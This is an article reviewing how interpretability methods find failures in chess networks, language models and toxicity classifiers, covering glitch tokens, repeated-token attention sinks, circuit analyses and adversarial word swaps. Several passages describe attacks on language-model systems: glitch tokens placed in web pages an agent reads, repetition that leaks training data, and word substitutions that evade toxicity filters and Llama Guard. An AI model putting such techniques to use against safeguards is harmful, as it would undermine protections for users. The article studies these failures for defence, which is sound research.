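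The most direct test used puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting that one attention weight dropped the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, so in those puzzles the solution clearly depended on look-ahead. In the other 70%, it may have depended on look-ahead through other routes, or partly on simpler cues such as a bias toward checks.

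The network's value head seems to support the paper's reading. In 97% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network plays. But judging a position after the sacrifice is easier than finding the sacrifice, because it requires looking one fewer move ahead. In the puzzle with the queen on f1, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen captures and 99.8% after.

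The paper's five other worked examples show the same thing, with the network estimating winning chances of 20% or less in positions that are completely won. Both of the network's final judgements of the original position therefore miss the solution, so it would be too strong to say that the network knew the answer. The right move was available at layer 13, but the last layer did not use it.

### Steering against safe play

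The paper's explanation is that late layers have learned a preference for safe moves, which is sensible in ordinary games and wrong in these positions. To measure it, the researchers used the averages of Stockfish concepts described earlier. For each layer and concept,

preference = Σ *π*(*m*) · (*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*))

where *π*(*m*) is the layer's probability for move *m* and *c* is the concept's score. Early and middle layers put more weight on threatening the opponent. Late layers put more on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

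This shift could be a side effect of better play, since strong players don't leave their king exposed. To test whether it causes the failures, the researchers steered the network. They worked out the direction *g* in which a layer's activations would have to move to raise the final preference for a concept, averaged over positions from ordinary games, and changed the activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *r* · *g* / ‖*g*‖

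where *r* is the typical size of the layer's activations and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* makes the network care less about the concept. They chose the strength on half of the 10,000 puzzles and measured the result on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before most of the overrides. It raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the strength that worked best on the full set, the network solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it.

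The 71.7% is less impressive than it sounds because the network originally failed every puzzle in that set, so changing the network can only help there. The general solve rate is a fairer measure because it also counts puzzles the network solved before the change but fails after it. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects, and all four safety-related concepts worked best in the direction the explanation predicts, which is good evidence that caution plays a part.

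The steering result is weaker evidence that caution specifically overrides a finished solution. The same setting solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which is around 240 of the 519 gains. In those cases, the logit lens shows no sign that the network had computed the solution and then dropped it. A simpler explanation is that steering makes the network play more boldly, and bold play suits puzzles because composers and algorithms select them for surprising wins. Steering along some concepts unrelated to safety also helped, though less. A higher solve rate also doesn't mean that the steered network would win more games.

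The network is trained to match the moves that a search favors, but the search does not share its preference for quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on these puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move on average, and the right move came first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have corrected the network. They most likely never came up in training, much as large circular groups hardly ever came up in KataGo's games.

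### What reading the layers added

When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, the logit lens can roughly show whether it never found the solution or found it in an earlier layer and then lost it. Behaviour alone can't show this, and the difference matters for repairs. If the solution is present at layer 13, a small correction near the output may be enough. If it is missing from every layer, the network probably needs more training or a deeper search.

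But the study used the network's internals to explain its failures in detail, not to find them. The positions came from a public collection of puzzles with solutions, so anyone could have run the policy network on them, listed its wrong answers, and soon noticed that many of the missed moves were sacrifices. The main experiments take only two to three days on a workstation with two graphics cards, but running the puzzles takes far less time.

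A detector could use the logit lens to search for such positions without the answers, by flagging every position where a middle layer strongly favours a move that the final layer rejects. This would raise a great many false alarms, because the final layer is usually right to reject the move. The full network is rated almost 600 Elo points above layer 13, so by the standard formula it would score about 97% against that layer. In one solved puzzle, layer 3 gives 86.8% probability to a greedy rook capture that the final layer correctly reduces to 0.2%. In another, layer 12 gives 51.7% to the wrong rook move. Somebody would still have to find out which of the rejected moves were good.

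The value head can help with that, and using it needs only grey-box access. A tester can check the network's two outputs for consistency by using the value head to score the position after each legal move, then looking for a move that scores much better than the policy's choice. Going by the paper's 97% figure, the right move would score higher than the policy's choice in nearly all the filtered forgotten puzzles, though the tester would have to set a threshold and count the false alarms here too.

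Results from other Leela networks suggest that the check would be useful. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer design that Leela now uses and compares two ways of choosing a move without search. Playing the move the policy network ranked highest solved 93.5% of a 10,000-puzzle test set, while playing the move that led to the position with the best value solved 97.2%. For an older convolutional network, the figures were 82.1% and 92.5%. The second method therefore removed more than half of the errors in both networks. It needs one evaluation per legal move, or about 20 in a typical position, but doesn't require anyone to inspect activations.

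Leela's normal search does something similar, so forgotten puzzles matter less in a real game than circular groups do in Go. A low policy probability only delays when the search first tries the sacrifice. After that, the value network rates the resulting position very highly, and the search keeps returning to it. With enough search, Leela solves forgotten puzzles. It would need less search if it took its move probabilities from layer 13, although the final layer's probabilities work better on puzzles the network already solves. KataGo's search doesn't correct its mistake in this way, because its value network also misjudges the circular group.

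*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* does not train an opponent to exploit the weakness, and doing so would be awkward. To benefit from a missed sacrifice, an opponent has to allow Leela a winning move and rely on Leela not playing it. If Leela searches slightly longer than expected, it finds the move and the opponent loses. The best use of the weakness might be a reckless attack that only a sacrifice can refute. This could work against the policy network without search, which always plays its top-ranked move. Games between that network and an opponent trained to attack this way would show whether it does.

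The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, so the effect isn't an accident of one training run. But they did the patching and steering on only one network, and they don't know how its last layer implements the preference for safety. Without knowing that, it is hard to predict anything more specific about new positions than that the network will sometimes miss a sacrifice.

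### Tracing single features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to supply this kind of detail by following individual features through BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained a sparse stand-in for each part of every layer. The stand-ins are related to sparse autoencoders, but they learn to imitate what a part of the network computes rather than to reconstruct its activations. Researchers can then follow a calculation from one layer to the next through features that people can often name, such as "square that the opponent's rook defends".

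To explain a move, the team switches off each active feature one at a time and records how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with large effects, measure how these features influence each other in the same way, and draw the result as a graph. Two candidate moves in the same position usually depend on different features. The 100 most important features for each of the top two moves overlapped by about 7% on average.

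In their main example, White's queen on h3 can capture on h7 with checkmate, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. The graph for the mating move includes sensible features, some representing that White's bishop on d3 protects h7 and another marking the squares that Black's rook defends. When the team made the network treat h7 as one of those squares, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook really could recapture.

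The graph also contained a feature that only detects White's own pawns. Switching it off at g2, where a pawn protects the queen, raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence, so it is less likely to find an immediate win when its queen is well protected. They suggest this may be a source of blind spots.

The pawn's effect is beyond doubt, but how it arises is less certain. The team traced part of it to a later feature that tracks whether White's queen can be exchanged. Steering that feature raised the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, while switching off the pawn feature raised it by 62. Another link, involving a rook's threat to the white king, changed the rival pawn capture by about 3 points. Most of the pawn's influence must come through routes these experiments don't cover.

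One can also find the pawn's influence without using features. Taking the pawn off the actual board raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. Someone with access only to the network's outputs could remove the pieces one at a time and see which removal raises that probability. This takes at most 30 evaluations, since both kings have to stay on the board. The features add a possible reason for the pawn's influence, which can be tested in other positions. If protecting the queen lowers the probability of the mating move, the network should give mates in one a lower probability when a pawn guards the mating queen than when nothing does. A few hundred such positions would be enough to test this, and a clear difference would confirm a prediction derived from the features.

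The example explains a single hesitation that was already visible in the output. That hesitation wouldn't hurt Leela in a game, because the search scores checkmate exactly as soon as it tries the move. Still, the finding agrees with the forgotten puzzles. Two teams using different methods on different Leela networks both found that defensive considerations make the network less likely to choose a winning attack. Lin and colleagues' other cases concern good moves, including a difficult sacrifice that the network finds.

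Monroe and colleagues also traced features in Maia-3, a model that predicts what human players will do. They trained a network to pick out 8,192 features and labelled a sample of them by looking at the positions and squares where each was most active. Many corresponded to familiar tactics such as forks and pins. They call these results preliminary and did not use them to look for weaknesses. Maia-3 would be an odd place to start looking, because it is supposed to reproduce human mistakes, so missing a checkmate is correct if the human player missed it too.

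## Scanning a language model's weights for badly trained tokens

The chess studies began with positions that a network got wrong. People can look for one kind of weakness in language models by starting with the weights instead. They search for tokens that hardly appeared in training, then test whether the model mishandles them. This works well, but mostly for reasons that don't apply to Go or chess.

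### How a token can miss its training

A language model's weights include a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The model looks up a token's embedding whenever the token appears in a text. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, then repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Strings that are common in the sample therefore become single tokens.

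A token can end up badly trained when the sample differs from the text that the model later trains on. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several odd tokens to usernames on the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together by posting one number after another. One of them, " davidjl", probably comes from a user with 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Most likely, these names were common enough in the sample to become tokens, and the developers then left most of the posts out of the training text.

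A single file can be enough to put badly trained tokens in a model's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one list of answers to a word game.

Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. A vocabulary that contains " TheNitromeFan" may also contain " TheNitrome", which the procedure built as an intermediate step. The tokenizer never uses the shorter token when it encodes the full username. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* calls such leftovers subtoken artifacts.

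When a prompt contains a badly trained token, the model looks up an embedding row that training barely changed, and its reply can be bizarre. People call tokens that cause such replies glitch tokens.

### Whether the weights or the behaviour came first

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a set of strange tokens by accident while working on a way to generate prompts that produce a chosen output. They wanted to know whether tokens with similar embeddings have related meanings, so they grouped the embeddings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights, into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up, although they rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest.

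The pair found little explanation for the strings in web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about them. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions evaded similar requests, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user.

Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), states that they discovered the tokens in GPT-2's embeddings and saw the bizarre behaviour only later, when they prompted GPT-3 models. They had not predicted that ChatGPT would fail, and asked it out of curiosity. They also found the tokens in a different model from the ones that failed, since GPT-3's weights were private, but GPT-3 used the same vocabulary as GPT-2.

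Noticing an oddity in the weights doesn't always lead to finding a failure. In December 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research noticed that some of the same tokens were clustered together in GPT-2's embeddings. The researcher guessed, probably correctly, that they were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but not in the training text. When prompted with one of them, GPT-3 produced ordinary-looking code from a bridal shop's website, and no one took the matter further for a year.

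Rumbelow and Watkins also had trouble saying what was odd about the strange tokens' embeddings. They first guessed, wrongly, that these were the shortest ones. They then guessed that these embeddings lay closest to the average of all embeddings, which was true in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. But in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, they tended to lie as far from the average as possible.

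To get a fuller list, they asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens instead of relying on the weights. A second round with ChatGPT reduced the suspects to 374. They judged about 133 of these truly weird. The rest were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have run this black-box sweep without seeing any weights, but the researchers tried it because of what they had found in the embeddings.

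### A scan that works across models

Land and Bartolo turned this lucky find into a procedure. They first set aside tokens they could not test automatically, including fragments of characters and tokens that the tokenizer, the program that cuts up text, never produces. They then ranked the rest by how little training each seemed to have had. The ranking method depends on whether the model has one table of embeddings or two.

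Most of the models they studied have separate tables for input and output. In the input table, a row gets a training signal only when its token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If the token never appears, shrinking is all that happens to its embedding *e*:

*e* → (1 − *ηλ*) · *e*

where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the strength of the decay. For example, with *η* = 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, the row has only about 5% of its original length left after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting length, which is usually also small. For these models, a short input embedding is therefore suspicious.

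Other models, including GPT-2, use a single table for both purposes. To score each token as the possible next one, the model multiplies its row by the final activations *h*. Training then adjusts the rows of all tokens, including those absent from the text. For a token *i* that is not the correct answer, the adjustment is

*eᵢ* → *eᵢ* − *η* · *pᵢ* · *h*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave it. A token that is never the correct answer only ever gets pushed away from *h*. All such tokens get pushed in much the same direction, so their embeddings end up pointing the same way, though they need not be short. This probably explains why Rumbelow and Watkins's first guess failed.

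For these models, Land and Bartolo took some tokens that they knew to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and averaged their embeddings to get a reference direction *u*. They then ranked every token by its cosine distance from *u*:

distance(*i*) = 1 − (*eᵢ* · *u*) / (‖*eᵢ*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small value is suspicious.

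Finally, they tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would lead a model to produce almost any normal token with high probability. If a token's probability stayed below 1% on every prompt, they counted it as confirmed to be badly trained.

### What the scan found in OLMo

OLMo is an open model with public training data, so the ranking could be checked against the true token counts. The less often a token appeared in training, the more suspicious its embedding looked, and this held across ten orders of magnitude.

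They also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version and confirmed 191. When they tested only the 993 most suspicious, they confirmed 175. (The paper's overview of all models gives 178.) The share of the bad tokens that the scan caught, its recall, is

175 / 191 ≈ 92%

and the share of tested tokens that turned out to be bad, its precision, is

175 / 993 ≈ 18%

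Testing 993 tokens at random would have confirmed about

993 × 191 / 49,575 ≈ 4

so the scan does about 46 times better than chance. It finds nearly all the cases with 2% of the tests.

A precision of 18% means that more than four in five tested tokens were false alarms, but checking each one takes only a few short prompts. Most of the false alarms were further down the ranking, and Land and Bartolo found none among the most suspicious tokens. The 92% is less certain than it looks because it depends on the prompt test being correct, and some tokens pass the test but still cause mistakes elsewhere.

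These are derived predictions, since Land and Bartolo already knew from GPT-3 what effects a badly trained token can have. They are still strong, because the scan identified particular tokens in each model before the prompt test, and anyone can count how many predictions were wrong.

The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
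| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX was trained on the text collection used to build that tokenizer, while OLMo was trained on different text and has about 18 times as many confirmed tokens. This is good evidence for the proposed cause. GPT-J likewise has far more confirmed tokens than GPT-2, whose vocabulary it uses. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the test in GPT-J but isn't among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, where Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed it.

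The mismatch isn't the only factor, since there is a fourfold difference between the two Gemma models. For Qwen1.5, the 2% limit was clearly too low. Since 83% of the tested tokens are bad, many more probably fall just outside the limit.

### Closed models and later detectors

The scan needs white-box access, but its results can carry over to closed models. Several open models had reused the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's models on the tokens that had failed in the open ones. Every pre-GPT-4o model they tested mishandled many of these tokens. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) instead automates a search for such tokens on GPT-4 itself.

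EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes using these failures to match OpenAI's instruction-following models to the base models they came from.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Checking a whole vocabulary this way typically took more than a week. Glitch tokens often have similar embeddings, so their tool, GlitchHunter, groups neighbouring tokens, tests some from each group, and continues only with groups that contain failures. It needed 73% fewer queries than a full check but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

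*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses activations instead of embeddings. It records the activations in a model's layers while the model is asked to repeat normal tokens and glitch tokens, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier averaged 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Unlike an embedding scan, this method first needs a labelled sample of the model's failures. A third tool, GlitchMiner, uses gradients to search for the tokens that make the model's answer most uncertain.

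These tools' scores aren't directly comparable because the teams define a glitch so differently. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a fifth of its vocabulary, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base model. Most of the gap probably comes from Land and Bartolo's much stricter test, though they also tested only 639 candidates.

The same caution applies to recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on repeating tokens, spelling them and measuring their length. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one task on 17.2% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.9%. By comparison, Land and Bartolo's 556 confirmed tokens are only 0.4% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary. The higher figures don't show that neglected tokens have become more common, because a model that processes whole tokens rather than letters can easily miscount the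 letters in a well-trained token. But Tang and colleagues also cite cases in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem hasn't gone away.

A developer who knows the bad tokens can also repair them without access to the weights, using software that replaces each one with smaller tokens that spell the same string. GlitchPatch searches for the best replacement for each bad token and leaves all others alone. Deleting the merging rules that create the bad tokens is simpler, but it broke normal words. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from producing "Infrastructure" as a single token, and the model then failed on that word. GlitchPatch fixed 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models without breaking any normal ones. GlitchProber, which corrects activations while the model runs, fixed about half in an earlier set of five models.

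### Why it works here, and where it stops

A badly trained token is easy to spot because it has its own row of weights. A Go network, by contrast, evaluates large circular groups with the same weights it uses for every other position, so no one knows how to tell from the weights that these groups were rare in training.

The candidates also form a short, complete list, and each is easy to test. Asking the model to repeat a string takes seconds, and the right answer is obvious. By contrast, someone who suspects that an engine misjudges a type of Go position has to construct examples and then work out who is winning. But the short list and easy tests also make a black-box search of the whole vocabulary practical, as Rumbelow and Watkins showed. Reading the weights therefore saves time here, but it doesn't reveal anything that testing could never find.

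Even this trace depends on how developers train a model. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output embeddings instead. The trace is harder to interpret in GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model that shares a vocabulary with GPT-5. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes using the model's weights to choose strings for testing GPT-5. Many of the Chinese strings that GPT-5 could not translate had unusually long embeddings rather than short ones. One commenter warned that several factors affect an embedding's length, so length alone can't establish whether a token was badly trained.

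Developers can use the scan before release. Land and Bartolo recommend doing so after small trial runs, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. Their checks of tokenizers have led to repairs, including one by the Gemma team.

Anyone who can put text in front of a model can trigger these faults, for instance through a web page that an AI agent reads. Land and Bartolo warn that such tokens might help an attacker get around a model's safeguards, but the damage is usually a wrong or absurd answer. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, describes a game about building forts. The scan can't find failures that involve only well-trained tokens, such as those that can occur when an ordinary word is repeated many times.

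## Circuit analysis of language-model failures

When a language model has to repeat one ordinary word hundreds of times, it may drift into unrelated text. Researchers reported in 2023 that ChatGPT revealed memorised training data when this happened. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to a circuit and uses that circuit to predict which other inputs will cause it.

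### Why a long repetition looks like a beginning

At each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and all earlier ones:

output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, with *aⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σ exp(*s*)

where *vⱼ* is the information from token *j* and *sⱼ* is a score for its relevance. The weights *aⱼ* always add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere. Language models usually learn to put it on the first token, which adds very little to the average. Researchers call this an attention sink, and earlier work linked it to a model's ability to write fluently.

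Later layers therefore need some way to recognise the first token. Yona and colleagues studied this mainly in LLaMA-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. LLaMA-2 encodes only how far apart its tokens are, without numbering them. In its first attention layer, the heads favour tokens other than the current one. But a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token must put all its weight on itself. Its output is therefore unmixed, and differs so clearly from the mixed outputs of later tokens that a single neuron can separate first tokens from all others.

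Soon afterwards, one or two neurons respond to this mark and add very large values to the token's activations, which attract the spare attention of later heads. To find these "sink neurons", the team switched off the neurons that contributed most on the first token. This shrank the unusually large activations, both on first tokens and on long repetitions.

Repetitions trigger the same neurons because an average over many identical things equals any one of them. Every copy of a word brings the same information *v* into the first layer, so only the tokens before the run can make the result a mixture. Their influence fades as the run grows. If every score lies between −*B* and *B*, and *k* other tokens come before *n* copies of the repeated one, the other tokens together get at most

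*k* / (*k* + *n* · exp(−2*B*))

of a head's weight. With 20 earlier tokens and *B* = 1, for instance, this limit is 13% after 1,000 copies and about 1.5% after 10,000.

Yona and colleagues prove a more general result for the whole transformer. As the number of copies of a token grows without limit, the activations of the last copy approach those of the token alone. The proof covers any method of encoding position that affects only the attention scores and keeps them bounded, which includes nearly all methods in use. It doesn't show how many copies it takes in a real model, so the team measured that.

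| Model | Repetitions needed to produce a sink | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024. Some tokens in LLaMA-2 never produced a sink, however often Yona and colleagues repeated them in their tests, so the explanation is incomplete. The researchers also don't know how a misplaced sink leads a model to reproduce its training data, which is the most worrying symptom.

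### A second class of inputs

Up to this point, the work explains a failure that was already known. The 2023 report of the failure had even noted that the activations of repeated tokens drift towards those of the first token.

The prediction came from analyzing LLaMA-2's first layer. For many tokens, the output of a single head is enough to mark a first token. Which head does this depends on the token, so these tokens can be grouped by head. If a head doesn't distinguish the members of its group from a lone token, then a sequence of different tokens from that group should also trigger the sink neurons, even without repetition.

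The prediction held in two pairs of tokens that Yona and colleagues report. The second token's activations reached about 90% and 75% of the size of the first token's, far above the usual level. The prediction is useful because a filter that blocks long repetitions would let these inputs through. Someone with only black-box access would probably not have thought of them, because LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens make about a billion possible pairs and the groups don't follow the meanings of the words.

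The prediction is well confirmed inside the network, but there is less evidence that these inputs cause the same failure in the model's output. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often the inputs make a model diverge or leak training data, which they say is difficult to assess. The grouping also depends on details of LLaMA-2's first layer that the other models don't share, though all four have sink neurons.

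Yona and colleagues also used the circuit to design a small patch. It copies a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no sink, to every later token, so only the first token can become a sink. They report that this stops both kinds of input from causing the failure, but they give sample outputs rather than a success rate. On five standard benchmarks, the patched LLaMA-2 scored within one percentage point of the original. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each benchmark, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on one. The team calls these changes negligible, which is reasonable, though Mistral's losses on every benchmark suggest that the patch makes it slightly worse.

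### Starting from a task the model does well

Researchers can also look for weaknesses in a working circuit before anyone has seen it fail. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) did this with GPT-2 small, using the task of finishing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna".

In the circuit's three main steps, some attention heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others use this to turn attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name. This suggests that the model should have trouble if both names occur twice, so the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Anna again. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence mentioned Tom instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

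The order of events makes this an advance prediction. But the model still chooses correctly in three cases out of four, so it doesn't fail consistently enough for this to be a blind spot. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. Repeating the other name is a fairly obvious thing to try.

The three-step description also predicts far more failures than occur. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have none left to choose from when both names appeared twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on their own sentences. They compared the full model with the circuit running alone, with all activations outside the circuit replaced by averages. The table shows their average scores converted into the chance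 of choosing the right name over the wrong one.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 97% | 96% |
| Twice | 89% | 94% |
| Three times | 77% | 96% |

The circuit alone hardly gets worse, while the full model gets much worse. Nainani and colleagues found that the averaging reveals the answer because it cuts off the paths that would mark the right name as repeated, so the heads that suppress repeated names can act only on the wrong one. Both the verbal description and the isolated circuit would therefore mislead someone trying to predict failures. The description suggests that the model will fail nearly always, and the circuit suggests that it will hardly fail at all.

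*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports errors in the other direction. In some ordinary sentences of this type, the full model ranks the right name first but the isolated circuit ranks the wrong one first. A circuit that agrees with the model on average can therefore still raise false alarms on individual sentences.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position along a curve in its activations, and attention heads transform the curve to help predict where the line should end. The team also found "visual illusions", character sequences that distort the count. Because the research began with a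 working skill, this finding is closer to an advance prediction than Yona and colleagues' result. However, an attacker would gain little from these illusions, because the damage is a misplaced line break.

### A feature that tracks failure without causing it

Researchers can record features on many inputs and see which are more active when the model fails, without working out a circuit. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tried this on the same name task in GPT-2 small. They ran 300 sentences through the model and a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, which took about ten minutes on a laptop. The model failed on 61 of the sentences.

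The feature that best separated failures from successes was 56 times more active on the failures. Its automatic label referred to cryptographic keys, but the feature responded when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object and on 19 of the other 255.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested and rejected the explanation that GPT-2 small loses track of names because it confuses house keys with encryption keys. Switching off the encryption-key feature lowered accuracy on sentences with keys from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they repeated the study with five sets of random sentences, the model failed on at least 75% of the sentences with keys in every set, but the feature ranked first in only one. A simple classifier using the original activations predicted failures as well as one using the 100 best features (0.929 and 0.927, where guessing scores 0.5).

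The failures may be less serious than they look. The scoring counts any first word other than the expected name as an error. "Gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", so many of the 42 answers may be sensible continuations. This would also fit the much lower error rate in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which compared only the probabilities of the two names.

The audit did bring a real pattern to light, but sorting the failed sentences by object would have done the same.

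### When the attack comes first

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) has GPT-2 small complete acronyms. For example, given "Chief Executive Officer" and the letters "CE", the model should supply the "O".

The researchers began with the circuit, patching each of the model's 144 attention heads with activations from phrases that had a different third word. Three heads mattered most, and they seem to find the third word and copy its capital letter.

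They then searched for third words that the model gets wrong. The search uses a gradient to find which small change to a word's embedding would make an error more likely. It moves the embedding in that direction, replaces the result with the nearest real noun, and repeats. They collected 1,000 failures this way. According to the paper, words beginning with A were six times more likely to appear among these failures than in the original data, and words beginning with S were three times more likely.

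Finally, the researchers measured how much each head pushed the model towards or away from the right letter in the failed cases. Head 10.10 pushed it away the most, and tended to promote Q when the right letter was A or S.

The gradient search found the weakness without using the circuit. The search uses the whole model, a list of nouns and a starting phrase, so it would have produced the same failures if nobody had identified the three heads. The final step measured all 144 heads, so it would have singled out head 10.10 without the circuit analysis. The analysis does help explain what that head normally does.

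The task may not have required a gradient search. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that trying every combination of words quickly becomes impractical as the number of words grows, but here only one word changes. One could run every noun through a sample of phrases and count the errors by letter, using only the model's outputs. This would also measure the actual error rate for each letter. The frequencies in the 1,000 failures don't measure it, because the search may find some nouns more easily than others.

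In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) applied a similar procedure to classifiers that flag abusive comments. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets, Jigsaw (comments written by people) and ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minority groups). Then, with full access to each classifier's weights, they swapped words in the text for similar ones until the classifier changed its answer. This attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of examples, depending on the classifier and dataset.

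Next, they switched off one attention head at a time and tested the classifier on the successful attacks, where its accuracy was close to zero by construction. On Jigsaw, switching off a single head raised BERT's accuracy on these examples by 50.5 percentage points and RoBERTa's by 70.4. Switching off heads they had selected using half of the examples worked almost as well on the other half. On ordinary comments, switching off the two most vulnerable heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

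These numbers look much better than they are. Of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments, only 583 were toxic, while the attack succeeded on 5,026 against BERT and 2,415 against RoBERTa. Even if the attack fooled both classifiers on every toxic comment, at least 88% of its successes against BERT and 76% of those against RoBERTa must have been harmless comments that the classifier now labeled toxic. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would therefore beat both repaired versions on the attacked examples and be right on 92% of ordinary comments.

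Furniturewala and Zubiaga's tests show that the head they switched off in each Jigsaw classifier mainly detects toxicity. When 90% of the test comments were toxic, switching off RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads reduced its accuracy by 36.9 points, which is almost certainly too large a loss for a moderation system.

ToxiGen is a fairer test for RoBERTa because nearly half of its attacked examples were toxic. Switching off one head recovered 23.5 points. Retraining on attacked examples worked better, reaching 58.9% accuracy on attacks, compared with 29.8% for switching off two heads. In Llama Guard 2, a safety filter with eight billion parameters, switching off one head recovered 37.3 points, but the effect on the filter's ordinary accuracy had not been measured.

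The toxicity study explains known failures. Researchers found the heads using examples that had already fooled the classifiers. Tests on held-out examples of the same attack show that the result is stable, but not that it predicts another kind of failure. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) also uses internals to explain and detect failures, in this case of safety refusals in chat models.

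### Familiar names and invented answers

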